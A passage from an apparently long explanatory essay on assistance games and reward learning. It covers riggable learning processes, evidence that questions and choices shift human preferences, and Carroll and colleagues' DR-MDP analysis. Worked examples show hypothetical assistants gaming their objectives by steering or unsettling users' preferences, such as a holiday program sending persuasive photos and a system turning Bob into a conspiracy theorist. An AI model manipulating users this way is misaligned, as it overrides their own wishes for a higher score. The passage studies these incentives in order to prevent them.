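The agent above breaks this condition because it gives "cake" a probability of 0.5 but expects that asking will raise it to 1. A reader of the post objected that an agent able to predict the answer must already know that cake is right. The disagreement turned out to be about what a possible world includes. The problem arises only if a world doesn't include what the programmer would say if asked, so that the answer isn't a fact until someone asks.

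In an assistance game with fixed preferences, θ is the same whether or not anyone asks about it. So if a holiday program is sure its user would say "company", it already believes she wants company and books the resort without asking.

### Discovering a goal and settling one

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this distinction. In its notation, h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and R is a reward function. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function after each history. An environment, μ, specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent did.

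A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can then help it find out which environment it is in, but cannot affect which reward function is right.

A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy π:

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R does not depend on π

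This must also hold from every later point in the interaction. A process that fails the test is *riggable*, meaning the agent can push the result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

The work's running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The first answer is final. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and being a doctor gives only 1 if medicine is the right one. The type of learning process depends on what the parents would say.

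| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since both would report the same fact |
| Each independently says either career with equal chance | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if the parents disagree, but does not change the odds |
| The mother says "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career |

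The process in the middle row is influenceable because the mother might say "banker" where the father would say "doctor". In that environment, asking the mother makes it certain that banking is the right career, and asking the father makes it certain that medicine is. If the right career were a fact about the environment, both answers would have to be true, which is impossible.

Suppose a program that plans holidays asks a user whether she wants quiet or company. She always says "quiet" on a Friday after a hard week and "company" on a Sunday. If the program takes her answer as final, the day it asks determines which holiday she gets. A program that accounted for this pattern would learn nothing about her preference from either answer and would need a better question.

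Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and its reward is 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded for a white win when it plays black, and vice versa. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

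Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. However, the matching uninfluenceable process can have odd goals. In one such process for the child whose parents answer independently, if both would say "banker", the right reward is 1.5 times the banker score minus 0.5 times the doctor score, even though neither parent asked for a penalty on practising medicine.

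### Losing by every standard

A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that every candidate reward function ranks below another available action. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the score by 1 whichever career is right.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker score | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor score | 0 | 1 |

Both scores favour asking the father. But a child who asks the mother will use the banker score and get 9, while a child who asks the father will use the doctor score and get 1. The child therefore asks the mother.

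This is an example of what Armstrong and colleagues call *sacrificing reward with certainty*, which means following one policy when another is sure to do better by every reward function the process could select. They proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. They also proved that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. The relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserving weighted averages and leaving the rest of the learning process unchanged.

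The proof constructs a table much like the one above. It starts from a point where two actions lead to different average reward functions. It then assigns scores so that the first action scores 1 lower than the second under every candidate, but leads to a candidate that gives much higher scores.

A riggable assistant might behave well with its current reward functions, since the theorem does not imply that every such assistant will sacrifice reward. But its learning rule does not prevent it from sacrificing reward, so a designer who later changes the reward functions could cause it to do so without changing the rule.

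### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 if banking is the right career, the stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is, and the agent loses 0.1 with every step. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its goal. Until then it gives the two careers equal weight, even if it can predict the answers.

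The experiments compared a standard agent, which treated the mother's answer as the truth, with a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own goal | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
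| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either with equal chance | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but the money counts in full only after she has said it. The agent therefore makes a pointless trip of four extra steps.

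In the second case, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asked the father, its best option would then be to collect the stethoscope, for a score of 0.7. As long as it doesn't ask, the money counts as 5, half of 10, so it takes the money and scores 4.9 by its own calculation. Its true score is −0.1, because the money is worth nothing to a doctor.

In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. It does as well as it expected when the parents agree, but when they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, which lowers the average to 2.45.

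The values are simple enough to check by hand, but the experiment shows that an ordinary trial-and-error algorithm finds these policies. It repeated the training 1,000 times for each setting.

An information bonus would not fix the standard agent. If the designer computed the bonus from the agent's official 50-50 belief, the pointless question would count as a full bit of information, although the agent already knows the answer. In the second case, the agent would ask only if the bonus's weight β exceeded 4.2. In the third, asking either parent would provide one bit, so the agent would still ask the father.

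### Learning what she would have said

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general repair. The designer picks a default policy, π₀, and defines the right reward function as the one the learning process would have reached if the agent had followed that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

Since π₀ is fixed in advance, nothing the agent actually does can change the result, and the new process is uninfluenceable.

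Armstrong and colleagues explain this with the example of an envelope. If an agent's goal is to maximise whatever reward was written in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that goal. If the goal is to maximise whatever reward will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the goal is to maximise whatever reward would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it, because its own message is not evidence of what would otherwise be there.

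The repair still requires the designer to choose a default policy and to define "asking" and "parent" in terms a machine can apply. On the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, which made her the authority. If the default had been to ask the father, the correct career in the first case would have been medicine. If it had been to ask nobody, both careers would have kept equal weight permanently and the agent would always have taken the money.

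People also lose some freedom to change their minds about the process. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer must decide a great deal in advance. To be able to correct the assistant later, the designer would have to give up part of this protection or provide another way to make corrections.

For the holiday program, a reasonable default might be one neutral question on an ordinary day, before the user has seen any pictures. The program would then have to estimate how she would have answered that question from what she says after seeing fifty pictures of empty beaches. If she has since learned that the resort has a quiet wing, she may no longer want the program to use that answer.

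### Whether questions change what people do

This matters in practice only if questions affect real people. A question can change someone's answer without changing what she wants. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Under fixed rules, the vehicle lost 1 point per move and gained 1 per coin and 50 for reaching the goal. A person might prefer the clip in which the vehicle collects more points or the one in which it makes better decisions, and these can be different clips.

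Training people to use one of these standards, or showing them the relevant totals, brought their answers close to that standard. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but it was significant only for some standards in some settings. An assistant could therefore use wording to change a person's answer without changing θ. Its learning is still uninfluenceable if its model of the person accounts for the wording, but it can rig the result if it takes her answer at face value.

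A question can also change what someone does next. Psychologists call this the *question-behaviour effect* or the *mere-measurement effect*. In one early study, 26% of students who had answered a question about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who had not.

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combines 116 tests covering about 55,000 people. Asking changed behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, which counts as a small effect. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished reduced it to 0.15. The effect was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them, and it was smaller when more time passed between the question and the behaviour. Questions about risky or undesirable behaviour had no clear effect.

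Later trials make even this modest estimate look high. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an effect of 0.06. The effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. Miles and colleagues still consider the effect real, partly because it was 0.07 in the trials with the lowest risk of bias, but they describe it as small and inconsistent.

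Neither analysis shows that questions change preferences. Someone who flosses more after answering a questionnaire may have remembered that she already meant to. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the several explanations they tested, including that questions bring existing attitudes to mind and that people dislike acting against their own predictions.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

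The evidence on choices bears more directly on preferences, because it measures how much people like things. In an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that ratings could shift toward the chosen option even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman rates a cottage and a resort 7 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise and she actually likes the cottage slightly more. She will probably choose the cottage and rate it higher the second time, because she already preferred it when she gave the first ratings. To test this, they had some people rate the options twice before choosing. Those ratings also shifted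 toward the option people later chose.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that the critique's mathematical result is incorrect as stated, and they point out that the pattern also appears in experiments that should be free of the flaw. But the practical problem remains. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) reproduced the pattern in a simulation in which preferences never changed. They also combined four experiments that corrected for the problem and found an effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies.

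In one of those experiments, people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only meaningless letters. Their choices therefore could not reveal any preference, yet they later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. This did not happen when a computer chose. The result was only just significant, and only on a one-sided test.

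More recent evidence is mixed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies covering 2,191 people. It found an effect of 0.40 and no sign that publication bias explained it.

In the same year, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no effect of earlier choices on later ones in a preregistered experiment with real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse, so the experimenters could control the choice without deceiving anyone. The participant then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse. Among the 586 people who always made the obvious choice, those who had first picked the targets chose them again in 6.05 of 8 pairs on average, and those who had first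 rejected them chose them in 6.02.

The two results are compatible. Money lotteries have exact odds and prizes, and a person facing an obvious choice feels no tension that she might resolve by changing her mind. The psychological studies mostly used difficult choices between things like holiday destinations, which people may know only by name. A holiday program's questions are more like these choices than like lotteries, so its designer should take the larger estimates seriously.

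### Preferences that form during the conversation

Sometimes a person has no existing preference that a question could change. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, people could state a preference right away or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. Nobody stated a preference on all ten features without this help. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation.

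Saracay and colleagues call these preferences "unlocked", but the study counted any written preference as a success. It did not test whether people would keep the preference or whether different examples would have led them to a different one.

The simulated shoppers in the accompanying benchmark avoid this difficulty because each has a target item from the start. Examples and explanations can make a shopper aware of more features of that item, but they cannot make her want a different one. So although the work describes preferences as constructed, shoppers in its model discover preferences they already have. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the shopper together picked the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation of up to five turns, whereas the model found it 94.3% of the time when given the full list of preferences.

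The counterfactual repair has a problem when a person has no settled view. If the default policy is to ask a question without explanation, the answer they would have given may be "I don't know". If the default includes an explanation, the designer has to choose which one, and that choice may determine what the person wants.

### When a free question does harm

A question that changes what someone wants violates the first condition of Good's theorem, that learning must not alter the state of the world. As London and Mohseni note, more information can then reduce the expected reward.

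Suppose the holiday program assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user wanting quiet and 0.4 to her wanting company. The cottage is worth 10 to her if she wants quiet, but the only available resort is poor and worth just 2 to her if she wants company. The wrong plan is worth 0. Booking the cottage without asking is worth 6 on average. Asking first raises that to 6.8, assuming she answers truthfully and asking has no downside.

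Now suppose the question also makes her wonder whether she would be lonely. If she wanted quiet, then with probability q she comes to want company before she answers. Asking is now worth 6.8 − 4.8q, judged by what she wants when she travels. If q is above one sixth, asking leaves her worse off on average, even though the question was free and her answer was true.

The human studies give only a rough idea of the size of q, since most measured behaviour or ratings. An effect of 0.06 would raise something that half of people do anyway to about 53%, so about one in twenty of the others would have switched. An effect of 0.24 would raise it to about 60%, or one in five of the others. If every switch were a change of taste, the larger effect would make this question harmful, but the smaller one would not. A designer can therefore usually keep Good's result as an approximation for a single neutral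 question, but has less reason to trust it when questions are leading or the user has no firm view.

An assistant that knows q can subtract the expected loss and decide not to ask. But it can also use what it knows about the effects of its questions to raise its score. If another wording would, with probability r, make a woman who wanted company want quiet instead, asking that question would be worth 6.8 + 3.2r. The assistant would then choose the leading question over a neutral one, because a user who wants quiet is easier to please.

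## When the assistant's actions can change preferences

A leading question can raise an assistant's score only if it affects what the person wants. It can't have that effect in the original assistance game, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left θ out of the game's transition rule. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model whose transition rule includes θ.

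### Putting θ into the transition rule

Their model is the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is again the set of states, and A is the set of the assistant's actions. The transition rule is now T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to state s′ and leaves the person with preference parameter θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same booking can score differently before and after her preferences change.

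The model does not determine which of those scores counts. One option is *real-time reward*, which scores each moment by the preferences the person holds at that moment:

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to this when they use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A designer who keeps the ordinary model and treats θ as part of the state is still choosing real-time reward under the most natural reading of that model, in which each step's reward depends on the current θ.

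A DR-MDP assumes that the assistant knows θ and how it changes. If θ is hidden, as in an assistance game, the assistant also has to allow for the effects of its own action when it updates its belief. Leaving out the state for simplicity, the update is

b′(θ′) ∝ P(o | θ′) × Σ_θ T(θ′ | θ, a) b(θ)

The sum accounts for how the action may have changed her preferences, and P(o | θ′) accounts for what the assistant then observes. If her preferences are fixed, the sum equals the old belief, so the assistant can become more certain only by observing. When its actions can change her preferences, it can also become more certain by changing them.

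To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with one that always does nothing, written π_noop. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences her preferences might follow over H steps:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

There is an *influence incentive* if and only if every optimal policy changes those probabilities.

This definition is broader than the control incentive that Everitt and colleagues identify from a causal diagram, because it includes side effects. Suppose photographs help a user choose between two cottages and also make her fonder of solitude. If every optimal policy shows them, the program has an influence incentive, even if the change in her taste adds nothing to its reward.

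Influence in this sense can also be harmless. Carroll and colleagues let θ cover everything that affects a person's evaluations, including her beliefs and moods, so telling her that the resort has a quiet wing might count as influence. They think a change in belief generally shouldn't be treated as a change in reward, but current methods for learning rewards from people don't separate the two. It can also be hard to compare an action with doing nothing, since a news feed, for example, has to show something.

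How easily an assistant can change θ depends on what kind of preference θ represents. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Hunger can change what someone wants within hours, while values are relatively persistent. A taste for quiet or company on one holiday is probably closer to a want than to a value, so a holiday program could plausibly change it.

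### Preferences that change by themselves

Changing preferences don't create an influence incentive if the assistant has no effect on the changes. Suppose a user wants quiet every winter and company every summer, whatever the holiday program does. Then T gives the same probabilities for θ′ under every action, so no policy can influence her preferences, though the program still has to keep track of them.

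*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies preferences of this kind over many rounds, with the whole sequence of preferences fixed before the first round. It gives efficient learning methods for both the person and the assistant. As the number of rounds grows, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

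The guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. The same work describes a game in which the assistant scores 1 for guessing the person's preference and 0 otherwise. The person has three possible preferences but only two signals. The best pair of policies in hindsight guesses correctly at least two thirds of the time. An opponent that chose each new preference after watching the earlier rounds could limit the players to guessing correctly half the time, however long they played.

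That opponent changes the person's preferences to make the assistant fail. If the assistant could change them instead, it could give the person the same preference in every round of the guessing game and always guess correctly. Fixing the sequence of preferences rules out both cases, so the work's guarantees don't cover an assistant that can change preferences.

Preferences that change by themselves affect an information bonus. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) point out that the total information available is typically limited when the environment is stationary, but can grow without limit when each step adds new randomness. If a user's favourite luggage colour changed at random every season, with four colours equally likely each time, the holiday program could gain 2 bits per season for as long as she used it. If each question made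 her worse off by 1, the program would ask every season once β exceeded 0.5. The questions would be a nuisance, but the program would have no way to make her taste change faster.

The value of information also depends on how long the information stays useful. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and after each toss there is a 99% chance that it is replaced by a new coin chosen the same way. Tossing the second coin reveals which kind it is, but it has almost always been replaced by the next toss. The best policy is to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents per toss on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option in proportion to its chance of being best, keeps tossing the second coin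 and earns at most 75 cents per toss on average.

An assistant may also need to learn much less than it could. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, show that the best action can change far less, in bits per step, than the situation that determines it. A user's tastes in luggage, music and food might all change every month while the best holiday for her stayed the same for years. An information bonus would still reward the assistant for learning about every change.

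### Making the answer true

Now suppose the holiday program can affect what its user wants. As before, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting quiet. The right plan is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and asking her a question subtracts 1. The program can also send her a message, such as a set of photographs of empty beaches. The message subtracts 0.5 for the time and attention it takes, and after reading it she wants quiet, whatever she wanted before.

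| What the program does | Scored by her taste during the holiday | Scored by her taste at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Books the cottage at once | 6 | 6 |
| Asks, then books | 9 | 9 |
| Sends the message, then books the cottage | 9.5 | 5.5 |

Under real-time reward, the best policy is to send the message. The message makes her want quiet, so the program becomes certain of her preference without finding out what she wanted before. This gives the program an incentive to simplify her preferences, even in a plain assistance game with no reward for information or for accurate predictions.

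The program chooses the message here only because it burdens her less than the question would. If the question's burden were 0.4, asking would be worth 9.6 and the program would ask. In Emmons and colleagues' examples with fixed preferences, easy communication also removed most of the reasons for hiding things from a person.

The value of sending the message also depends on how reliably it works. If it has probability s of changing the mind of someone who wants company, sending it is worth 5.5 + 4s, which is better than asking only if s is above 0.875. If the program can't ask, sending the message is better than booking at once whenever s is above 0.125. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. If the same is true of messages, people who haven't yet decided what they want would be the easiest to influence.

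Steering becomes more attractive as preferences become harder to learn. Suppose the right holiday is worth 10 to her but depends on five yes-or-no tastes, and a holiday that gets any of them wrong is worth nothing. Asking five questions would reduce her payoff by 5, leaving her with 5. A message that persuaded her to like one standard package would be better than asking if it reduced her payoff by less than 5.

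A lasting effect increases the advantage further. If her taste would otherwise change at random before each of ten yearly holidays, asking every year would be worth 90 in total, while one message that made her want quiet permanently would be worth 99.5.

### When unsettling pays

Suppose instead that the program is certain she wants quiet. It can book the cottage, worth 10, or first unsettle her, perhaps by repeatedly asking whether she will be lonely. Unsettling her subtracts 1 from the value, and her taste is then equally likely to settle on quiet or on company. Another question would reveal which, and would subtract a further 1.

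If either taste is worth 10 when satisfied, unsettling her is a mistake, because the program would end up with 10 − 2 = 8 instead of the 10 it would get by booking the cottage at once. Unsettling her raises the value of her answer from 0 to 5, but it also lowers the value of booking without asking from 10 to 5. These changes cancel, so the program just loses the 2 from unsettling her and asking. Even without that loss, it could only match the value of booking at once, which would still be optimal, so there would be no influence incentive.

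The result changes if some preferences pay more than others. Suppose a satisfied wish for company is worth 20 and a satisfied wish for quiet is worth 10. Unsettling her and then asking is worth

½ × 20 + ½ × 10 − 2 = 13

which is better than 10. Unsettling her without asking afterwards would be worth only 9, because the program would book the resort and be right half the time. The program unsettles her only because it can then find out what she has come to want.

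The program does better if it can repeat the process. Whenever she says "quiet", it unsettles her and asks again, and it stops when she says "company". Each round subtracts 2 from the value, and it takes two rounds on average, so this strategy is worth 20 − 4 = 16. Her taste is unstable for a while, but she always ends up wanting company. Here unsettling is a slow way of simplifying. If a message that subtracted only 0.5 could make her want company directly, sending it would be worth 19.5, and the program would do that instead.

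With these numbers, the program scores higher by unsettling her preferences whenever a satisfied wish for company is worth more than 14. If the program learns its scores from star ratings, the difference might arise because she gives more generous ratings when she is in a sociable mood, rather than because sociable holidays make her happier.

Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which such a difference in scores leads to a result that neither set of preferences supports. Under a person's original preferences, doing nothing scores 5 per step and influencing her scores 0. Under her influenced preferences, the scores are 25 and 20, so she prefers the assistant to do nothing in either case. But over ten steps, always doing nothing gives a total real-time reward of 50, while influencing her at every step except the last gives 185. The riggable learner that gave up extra reward to ask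 the mother made a similar choice.

### Redrawing tastes for the bonus

With an information bonus, unsettling the user's preferences can increase the program's objective even if all preferences are equally rewarding and no decision depends on them. Suppose the program has already learned the user's favourite luggage colour. Showing her enough pictures of new suitcases makes her favourite equally likely to be any of four colours and lowers the objective by 1. Asking about it again lowers the objective by another 1 but supplies 2 bits, which earn a bonus of 2β. Each round therefore adds 2β − 2 to the objective, so if β exceeds 1, the program gains from repeating the round indefinitely.

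The entropy bound no longer limits the total. The chain rule still applies, but the unknown quantity is now the whole sequence of her favourite colours, and every redraw adds 2 bits to its entropy. If her favourite starts out equally uncertain, then after T rounds

H(θ₁, …, θ_T) = 2T bits

The possible bonus therefore grows for as long as the program runs. The possible harm also grows, because the earlier limit on how much of her own reward she could lose depended on the same bound.

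The value of β at which this starts depends on how many possibilities each redraw creates.

| Taste the program redraws | Information per round (bits) | Repeating pays when β is above |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet or company | 1 | 2 |
| One of four luggage colours | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight kinds of music | 3 | 0.67 |

The bonus therefore favours unsettling tastes with many possible values, whereas cheap steering favours leaving her with one.

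The program may also put off the booking. With β = 1.5, each round of redrawing and asking about luggage adds 1 to the objective. If a booking worth 10 would end the conversation, and the program discounts each later round by 5%, carrying on forever is worth 1/0.05 = 20, so it would never book her holiday.

Earlier research on curious agents ran into a similar problem. Some agents stared at a noisy television, and one remedy was to reward curiosity only about things the agent's actions could affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers exposed a weakness in this remedy by giving the agent a remote control, which let it produce the noise itself. Measuring information gain about a fixed θ avoids the original problem, but if θ includes a taste that the assistant can randomise, each random change gives the assistant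 something new to learn.

When the program can change θ, it also matters whether the designer measures the information from answers or the fall in the entropy of the program's belief. The two are equal on average when preferences are fixed, but here they can differ.

| What the program does | Information from answers (bits) | Net fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for her favourite of four equally likely colours | 2 | 2 |
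| Redraws a colour it already knows, then asks | 2 | 0 |
| Persuades her to like black, without asking | 0 | 2 |

A bonus for information from answers rewards the program for making her preferences more uncertain. A bonus for the net fall in entropy avoids this, but it rewards simplifying her preferences. Suppose the program can send a message that makes her like black, with a penalty of 0.5. Sending it adds 2β − 0.5 to the objective, while asking adds 2β − 1. Sending the message therefore scores higher than asking at every value of β, and the program sends it once β exceeds 0.25.

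The potential-based shaping described earlier avoids both problems. With φ(b) = −βH(b), redrawing the colour incurs a penalty of 2βγ. Asking at the next step earns 2β, which is 2βγ after discounting, so the two cancel. Persuading her also gains nothing overall, for the same reason that asking about luggage gained nothing when preferences were fixed. But shaping doesn't change the underlying reward, so if that is real-time reward, the program still sends the photographs of empty beaches.

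*Empowerment*, another information reward, creates a third kind of pressure. It measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about what happens next, so it is high where the agent can produce many different results and predict each one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a small grid where empowerment is highest in the central cell, at 2 bits, because four moves lead to four different cells. Suppose an assistant has four messages, each of which reliably gives a user a different favourite colour. If empowerment counts her taste as part of the result, the assistant can also score 2 bits at every step by picking messages at random. This gives it a reason to keep her easy to persuade, without any reason to ask her anything.

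We can write the conditions in these examples more generally. Let V(θ) be the value of the best plan for someone with preference θ. Let c be the cost of a question, m the cost of a message that gives her the preference θ*, and d the cost of a redraw, after which her preference has distribution q. All answers are reliable.

| Objective | Pressure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Simplify by steering her to θ* | V(θ*) − m is greater than E_b[V(θ)] − c and than the value of booking at once |
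| Real-time reward | Unsettle a known preference θ | E_q[V(θ′)] − d − c > V(θ) |
| Real-time reward plus a bonus for answers | Unsettle a known preference θ | E_q[V(θ′)] + βH(q) − d − c > V(θ) |
| Real-time reward plus a bonus for falling entropy | Simplify a taste that affects no decision | βH(b) > m, and m < c |

The two conditions for unsettling assume that the program has no easier way to steer the user directly. They also show how a bonus can change what the program does. If a satisfied wish for company were worth 12 and a satisfied wish for quiet 10, unsettling a user who wants quiet would be worth 9 without a bonus, so the program would leave her alone. It would unsettle her once β exceeded 1.

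### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example has the same structure as the holiday message, but the person strongly objects to the influence. At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The scores depend on his outlook at the time.

| Bob's current outlook | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
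|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, because Bob still has his original outlook when the system shows it to him. Each later one gives 100. Over H steps, doing nothing gives a total reward of 10H, and showing a conspiracy theory at every step gives 100(H − 1) − 100.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
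|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the interaction lasts three or more steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Ten steps of this would score −1,000 by his original preferences. If the interaction had no fixed end and later rewards were discounted, the same policy would be best whenever the discount factor γ was above 0.55.

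One objection is that −100 must understate how much Bob minds, and that perhaps he should score the change much lower if it would shape the next 30 steps of his life. His first score would have to be below −2,600 to prevent the influence over that period. Carroll and colleagues compare such an adjustment to strategic voting. The original Bob would be choosing his score to defeat the conspiracy theorist, who could respond by raising his own scores, and the adjustments would have no natural stopping point.

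### Longer horizons

Bob's example depends on particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also proved a general result. It covers cases with finitely many states and actions, no randomness and two possible sets of preferences. The person starts with the first set. An influence action, available in some state the assistant can reach, switches her permanently to the second. Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited number of steps. Theorem 1 states that if

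r̄(after influence) − r̄(best policy without influence) > ε

for some positive ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

The proof constructs a policy that goes to the state where influence is possible, influences the person and then collects the higher reward. Reaching that state and influencing the person take a fixed number of steps, so their effect on the average reward approaches zero as the horizon grows. For any given policy without influence, the new policy earns over ε more reward per step once the horizon is long enough. There are finitely many such policies, so one horizon is long enough for all of them.

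A large one-off penalty for influence therefore only delays the problem. Suppose a user gets a reward of 10 from each quiet holiday. A miserable campaign of persuasion would subtract 100 from her total reward, but it would permanently change her preferences so that she got 20 from each sociable holiday. From the eleventh holiday, her total would be higher than without the campaign. Subtracting 1,000 instead would postpone that to the 101st. A penalty that continued for as long as she held the new preference could remove the incentive, but the designer would have to decide which changes to penalize.

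The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Showing him conspiracy theories still earns more reward because the system can keep doing it, averaging nearly 100 per step compared with 10. The theorem also does not show that training will find the best policy. Carroll and colleagues say it is still unclear whether real recommender systems learn harmful forms of influence that increase reward only after a long time.

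### Why a shorter horizon can be worse

If long horizons encourage influence, an obvious remedy is to make the assistant plan only a step or two ahead. This can help because some influence takes too many steps for an assistant with a short horizon to carry out. Other influence is possible, but the reward it gains within the horizon doesn't make up for the reward it loses at first, as when the system has only two steps with Bob.

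A short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait gets more clicks now but leaves users disillusioned and less satisfied with whatever they see later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it until the end. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

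The holiday program could face the same choice. Suppose an honest listing is worth 5 to the user per visit. A misleading listing that promises a sea view for almost nothing is worth 8 in excitement, but it makes her distrust the program, so every later visit is worth only 2. A program that considers one visit at a time shows the misleading listing first, for a total value of 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 over ten visits. A program that plans all ten visits shows honest listings until the last one, for a total of 9 × 5 + 8 = 53. A program that always looks two visits ahead keeps planning to show the misleading listing later, so it never shows it and the total is 50.

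No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait might let a system learn to make users addicted. Even a single kind of influence may be optimal only for a middle range of horizons. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. They also construct a case in which the best policy switches between influence and inaction each time the horizon grows by one step.

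The real horizon may also be longer than the designer intends. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Such a system picks one video at a time, but its predictions depend on what it will recommend next. If it repeatedly retrains on the results of its own recommendations, each round estimates the long-term effect of the current policy. Picking the video with the highest prediction then improves that policy. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the policy a long-horizon planner would choose. A holiday program that picked each message by how many trips the user was likely to book that year could learn to change her taste in the same way, without planning beyond the next message.

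## Choosing whose preferences count and which influence to rule out

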